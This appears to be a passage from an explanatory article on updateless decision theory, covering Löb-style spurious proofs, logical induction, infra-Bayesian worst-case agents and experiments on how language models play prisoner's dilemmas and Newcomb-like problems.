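Local affineness also limits how much a strange hypothesis can affect the agent's choices. Suppose the agent's action in one situation changes the probability of some early observation by 0.03. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so actions in at most 33 situations can change it that much. This rules out a world that rewards one fixed policy and punishes any departure from it, because the action in every situation would then have a large influence. An agent that believed in such a world would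 defer to its original plan forever, however much evidence it saw.

The restriction also excludes some worthwhile problems. In the game with the red and green buttons, the effect of pressing green depends on the other press, so the game isn't locally affine. Diffractor handles such games by starting from a guess about the agent's present policy and considering only small changes to it, whose effects are approximately separate.

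An example called the Surprise Game shows how this works. The agent can take a safe payoff of 0.5 or fight a monster, which pays 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. The agent's average payoff is

0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

The average payoff is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 0.5625. An agent that ignored its effect on the monster would fight whenever 1 − p was above 0.5, so it would settle at p = 1/2 and average 0.5. Diffractor's agent estimates its own p and fights if, at that estimate, a slightly higher p would raise the average. Otherwise, it takes the safe payoff. If its estimates of its own behavior are accurate over many rounds, it ends up fighting about a quarter of the time.

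Small changes can also lead to a poor policy. In the button game, an agent that expects to press red more than two-thirds of the time gains by pressing red slightly more often, so it moves toward always pressing red. Diffractor expects this to be rare when a policy has very many entries, because the agent then has many directions in which to improve, but offers no proof.

The agent also learns from its own calculations. A policy can list a response to everything the agent might see, but the agent has to do calculations to choose the policy, and their results affect its choice. It could add those results to the list of observations, but it would then need further calculations to choose the responses to them. Diffractor's proposal instead lets the agent use the results of its calculations as they arrive. The aim is for the agent never to expect to do worse than if it had committed in advance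 and ignored them.

Versions of the agent that have done different calculations may disagree about what an action achieves. *Essential Miscellanea* suggests whose beliefs the agent should use:

- For effects on the future, it uses its present beliefs.
- For effects on a forecast in its past, it uses the beliefs of the earlier self whom the forecast was about to affect.
- For effects on a branch that didn't happen, it uses the beliefs of the latest self that didn't yet know which branch it would be in.

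In counterfactual mugging, the agent would therefore judge the effects on the tails branch by what it believed just before the coin landed, so it would pay. It would not be bound by a prior from its first day of operation. The agent may also break one of these promises if its present choice turns out to matter far more than its past self expected.

Diffractor reports that, under some strong assumptions, an agent gains at least as much by using UDT1.01 slightly more often as by using any other algorithm slightly more often. According to the series index, the eighth of ten posts will present the algorithm itself, but the index lists only five posts.

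### Taking $5 instead of $10

Even with unlimited computing power, the agent would need to judge what would follow from choices it isn't going to make. Once its program and input are fixed, its output is a mathematical fact. If the program takes $5, the statement "this program takes $10" is false in the same way as "2 + 2 = 5". In standard logic, a false statement implies everything, so "if I take the $10, I get $10" and "if I take the $10, I get nothing" are both true.

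An agent that relies on such implications can fail at the easiest possible choice. Suppose it may take either $5 or $10, and its program, which it can read, does the following:

1. It searches, up to some large length limit, for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y".
2. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5.
3. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

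Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The program can reason about P as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof within the limit. The search then finds a proof that favors the $5, and the program takes it.
2. The program gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true.
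5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.

If the limit is large enough, the program finds this proof and takes the $5. Everything it proved is true, but it wrongly uses "if I take the $10, I get $0" as a guide to what taking the $10 would have achieved. The program that Duclaux and colleagues found to defect against every opponent fails for the same reason.

One repair is to have the program first look for a proof that it *won't* take one of the sums, and take that sum if it finds such a proof. Now suppose P had a proof. Under the rules of the game, taking the $10 yields $10, so the second half of P can be true only if the program doesn't take the $10. The program could therefore prove that it won't take the $10, and would respond by taking it. This would make a proved statement false, so if the program's axioms prove only truths, P has no proof. For this to work, the first search has to allow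 slightly longer proofs than the second.

The repair prevents the agent from proving what it will do before it acts, but it doesn't specify what a predictor or a copy would have done if the agent had chosen otherwise. The agent still has to work that out from the implications it can prove, and in Newcomb's problem those depend on whether the agent or the predictor has the stronger axioms.

Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't avoid the problem. To evaluate the $10, an agent that conditions on its own act divides by the probability that it takes the $10. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it divides by zero. A programmer can prevent this by making the agent choose at random 1% of the time, with each sum equally likely. An agent that otherwise takes the $10 then loses only 2.5 cents per choice on average. But random choices can mislead the agent when a predictor forecasts only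 its deliberate ones. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Whenever a random choice makes it take only the opaque box, it finds the box empty, so it learns that taking one box is worthless.

### What logical induction supplies

The mathematical intuition has to give sensible probabilities to statements the agent hasn't had time to prove or refute. *Logical Induction* provides a standard for these probabilities by treating them as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price is the statement's probability. The prices meet the standard if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

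For example, suppose the market keeps charging 5 cents for shares in statements such as "the billionth digit of pi is 7". About a tenth of distant digits are sevens, so a trader who bought every such share would gain an average of 5 cents per share. To meet the standard, the market has to raise its price toward 10 cents, then lower it for particular digits if traders find an efficient way to tell that those digits aren't sevens. An agent with such a market can form reasonable beliefs about Omega's bet on a digit of pi before calculating the digit. It can also learn patterns in how programs behave, including its own.

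The market is less reliable about what would happen if the agent acted differently. A trader can bet on what the agent would get if it took the $10, but the bet is canceled if the agent takes the $5. If the agent always takes the $5, a trader can't make money by correcting a wrong price, so the price may stay wrong. The standard also concerns the long run, so it doesn't guarantee accurate prices on the day the agent has to decide.

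A UDT agent would also have to choose which day's prices to use as its prior. It can't ask what it would have believed if the digits of pi had been different, because, as *Essential Miscellanea* points out, that question has no objective answer. Diffractor tried to use a market of this kind inside UDT1.01 and found that it didn't work without changes.

Logical induction helps explain when an agent should wait. Suppose one of two acts is worth 10 and the other 0, and a day's calculation would reveal which is which. If both seem equally likely to be the better act, choosing either today has an expected value of 5, while deciding tomorrow has an expected value of 10. *Essential Miscellanea* argues that, under certain assumptions, an agent that uses logical induction's probabilities will come to expect that thinking longer will improve its decisions. One assumption is that committing to an act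 today has no advantage over doing the same thing tomorrow. This assumption is false if an opponent can see today's commitments but can't predict tomorrow's choice. Waiting then puts the agent at a disadvantage for the same reason as in a commitment race.

### Agents that plan for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Appel, treats the prior and the consequences of policies differently. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each possible world a probability and averages over all of them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also consider a set of worlds without assigning them probabilities. It values each policy by its average payoff in the world from the set where that policy does worst, then chooses the policy with the highest value.

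Kosoy told AXRP in 2021 that the theory solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar cases, which researchers had invented UDT to handle but had not fully formalized it. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she described the resulting behavior as more or less equivalent to FDT. She also credited Gilboa and Schmeidler with an equivalent update rule, expressed in different mathematics.

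The rule lets an agent learn from an observation without abandoning its plan. For each world, the agent keeps the probability that it would have made this observation and the expected utility from the branches that the observation has ruled out. It multiplies the value of what can still happen by that probability, then adds the expected utility from the ruled-out branches.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent can consider two ordinary worlds, one in which Omega has forecast that the agent would pay and one in which Omega has forecast that it would refuse. Neither world depends on the agent's policy. Instead, the programmer gives the agent an enormous imaginary reward for contradicting the forecast, so the worst case is always a world in which the forecast was right.

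The agent starts with $100, as in Dai's version, and learns that the coin has landed heads. Although this rules out tails, the tails branch still contributes ½ × $10,100 = $5,050 to the expected payoff if Omega predicted that the agent would pay, and ½ × $100 = $50 if Omega predicted that it would refuse.

| Response to heads | Omega forecast payment | Omega forecast refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
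| Pay | ½ × 0 + 5,050 = $5,050 | Enormous | $5,050 |
| Refuse | Enormous | ½ × 100 + 50 = $100 | $100 |

The agent pays. The two worst-case values equal the averages a UDT agent would calculate before the coin landed, so the agent has no reason to change its mind.

This method avoids the question of what would follow from an impossible output, because each world specifies what happens after every act. But someone still has to recognize that Omega's forecast depends on the agent's answer and design the worlds accordingly. *Essential Miscellanea* notes that the agent must also know what its policy does in the branches it isn't in, or it can't calculate what they contribute.

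Aryal and colleagues wrote the first working program of this kind in 2026. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's probability of taking one box and forecasts its choice with accuracy α. Always taking one box earns an average of 10α dollars, and always taking both earns 11 − 10α. At an accuracy of 0.5, one box earns $5 and both earn $6. At 0.9, one box earns $9 and both earn $2. Taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. Aryal and colleagues tested accuracies from 0.5 to 1, averaging over 1,000 episodes, and their agent earned the best possible reward at every accuracy.

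This is a modest test, because a UDT 1.1 program given the same complete model of the problem would have made the same choices by comparing the averages. The tested program handles only stateless problems, in which only what the agent has learned carries over from one round to the next. It works with a finite number of outcomes, a small set of hypotheses and a limited list of policies.

Another of their experiments shows the advantages and disadvantages of planning for the worst case more clearly. The agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay $1, one more often than the other. It should use the machine that pays more often in safe worlds, but in risky worlds that machine occasionally takes away $1,000. The Bayesian agents assign probabilities to the two kinds of world, while the infra-Bayesian agent does not. The table shows each agent's regret relative to the best policy.

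| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Rate of $1,000 losses | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | $9.60 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | $9.60 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | $609.60 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | $39.60 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | $0.40 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a bad prior causes, but does no better than a Bayesian agent with a good prior. When nearly all the worlds are safe, its caution costs it about $39. A programmer still has to decide which dangers to include in the set, and an agent that prepared for every conceivable danger would rarely have a reason to prefer one policy to another.

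### What language models do

Developers don't program language models with a decision theory, but the models often give advice about decision problems and increasingly deal with one another. In 2024, Oesterheld and four colleagues released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some test whether a model can work out what a given theory recommends, and others ask for the model's own view where decision theorists disagree. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) credits this work with first showing that more capable models tend to favor EDT over CDT. Anthropic found the same trend in 2026 when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7.

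A question meant to reveal a model's views on decision theory may measure something else. In one example, a user called Alice has written a machine learning program and asks an assistant if it has any concerns. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that acts more in line with CDT than with EDT. The model being tested is asked whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as favoring CDT. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on the model, objects that the answer obviously depends on more than the model's preferred decision theory. A model could think EDT is correct and still see no duty to raise the subject.

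Kundu and colleagues tested models' behavior rather than their stated beliefs. They had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. They instructed each model to maximize its own points and told it that the other player's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X ranging from 0 to 100. They ran each case ten times.

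| Model | Response to stated similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, and reach full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at 80% similarity, in 70% of runs, but never at 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| GPT-4o, from 2024 | Mixes both acts at every level |

When the prompt left out similarity altogether, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

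Where the six models in the first row switch depends on how they interpret the percentage. Suppose a model takes X as the probability that the other player will follow its choice, and expects the other player to defect otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 2X and defecting is worth 1, so the model should cooperate when X is above 50%. If it takes X as the probability that the two choices match, the formula for near copies gives a threshold of 75%. Kundu and colleagues found the first interpretation more often in the models' written reasoning.

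The models also responded to changes in the payoffs. The first interpretation gives a threshold of 20% when each player received 3 extra points if the other cooperated, and 11% when the bonus was 7 points. In these games, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost always once the stated similarity reached 10% to 30%. Their reasoning mentioned their own payoff throughout and rarely the total for both players, which suggests that they cooperated because they expected to gain.

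However, the models were poor at judging whether a similarity was relevant. In some cases, Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which carry no information about the other player's choice, so a UDT agent would ignore the score. Of the five models in this test, Gemini and Claude still cooperated more at higher scores. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the scores as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

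The models also overestimated how alike they were. Different models agreed on few answers to a very difficult exam, and when told the resulting low similarity scores, they defected almost every time and averaged 1.02 points. When they judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they gave high scores and averaged 1.62. They earned more only because each trusted a judgment that their actual answers didn't support. Kundu and colleagues chose models partly for their low cost, and warn that future models may examine such scores more critically.

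Models also differ in how they play repeated games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models, partly through a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of its choices and GPT-5 Nano in 1.5%. Opus sometimes cooperated even after the other player had defected. Gemini 3 Pro typically cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, as a UDT agent would against tit for tat. A model that cooperates in the last round isn't necessarily following UDT, because its developer may have trained it to be cooperative. In the study, a model's cooperation rate could be predicted well from its developer.

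None of these games can show whether a model is updateless. A researcher would have to observe what the model does in a problem such as the transparent boxes, after it has seen the million dollars.

### Dai's unsolved problems

Dai himself came to doubt whether UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggests that its supporters should have presented it to philosophers as a source of new problems instead of a clear advance. He lists seven problems that he had been trying to solve, or hoping others would, before he mostly stopped working on decision theory:

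1. People care about themselves in particular, and such preferences lead an agent to want to change itself. UDT just assumes that the agent doesn't have them.
2. Commitment races also happen between agents that are only thinking about each other, and it isn't clear how to make an agent updateless about logic.
3. UDT treats rules for estimating which observer one is as preferences, without saying where the preferences come from.
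4. If most agents in a population follow UDT and a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell them apart, the CDT agents do better in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.
5. Game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
6. UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code and inputs, which people can't do.
7. Nobody knows how to define what would follow from a different output, or whether any definition leads to reasonable decisions.

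Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of them and considered most wide open. Infra-Bayesianism makes progress on the seventh in cases where a programmer can write down how the predictor works. UDT1.01's rules about whose beliefs to use partly answer the second.

The experiments show that the sixth problem affects language models as well as people. A language model is a program, but it doesn't normally read its own code when it makes a choice. The models Kundu and colleagues tested had to estimate from a percentage what a UDT agent is supposed to work out from source code, and several treated a meaningless percentage as evidence.

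The fourth problem appears in the same experiment. If DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini are both told that they are 90% similar and choose as they did in the tests, DeepSeek cooperates and gets 0, while GPT-5.4 mini defects and gets 3.
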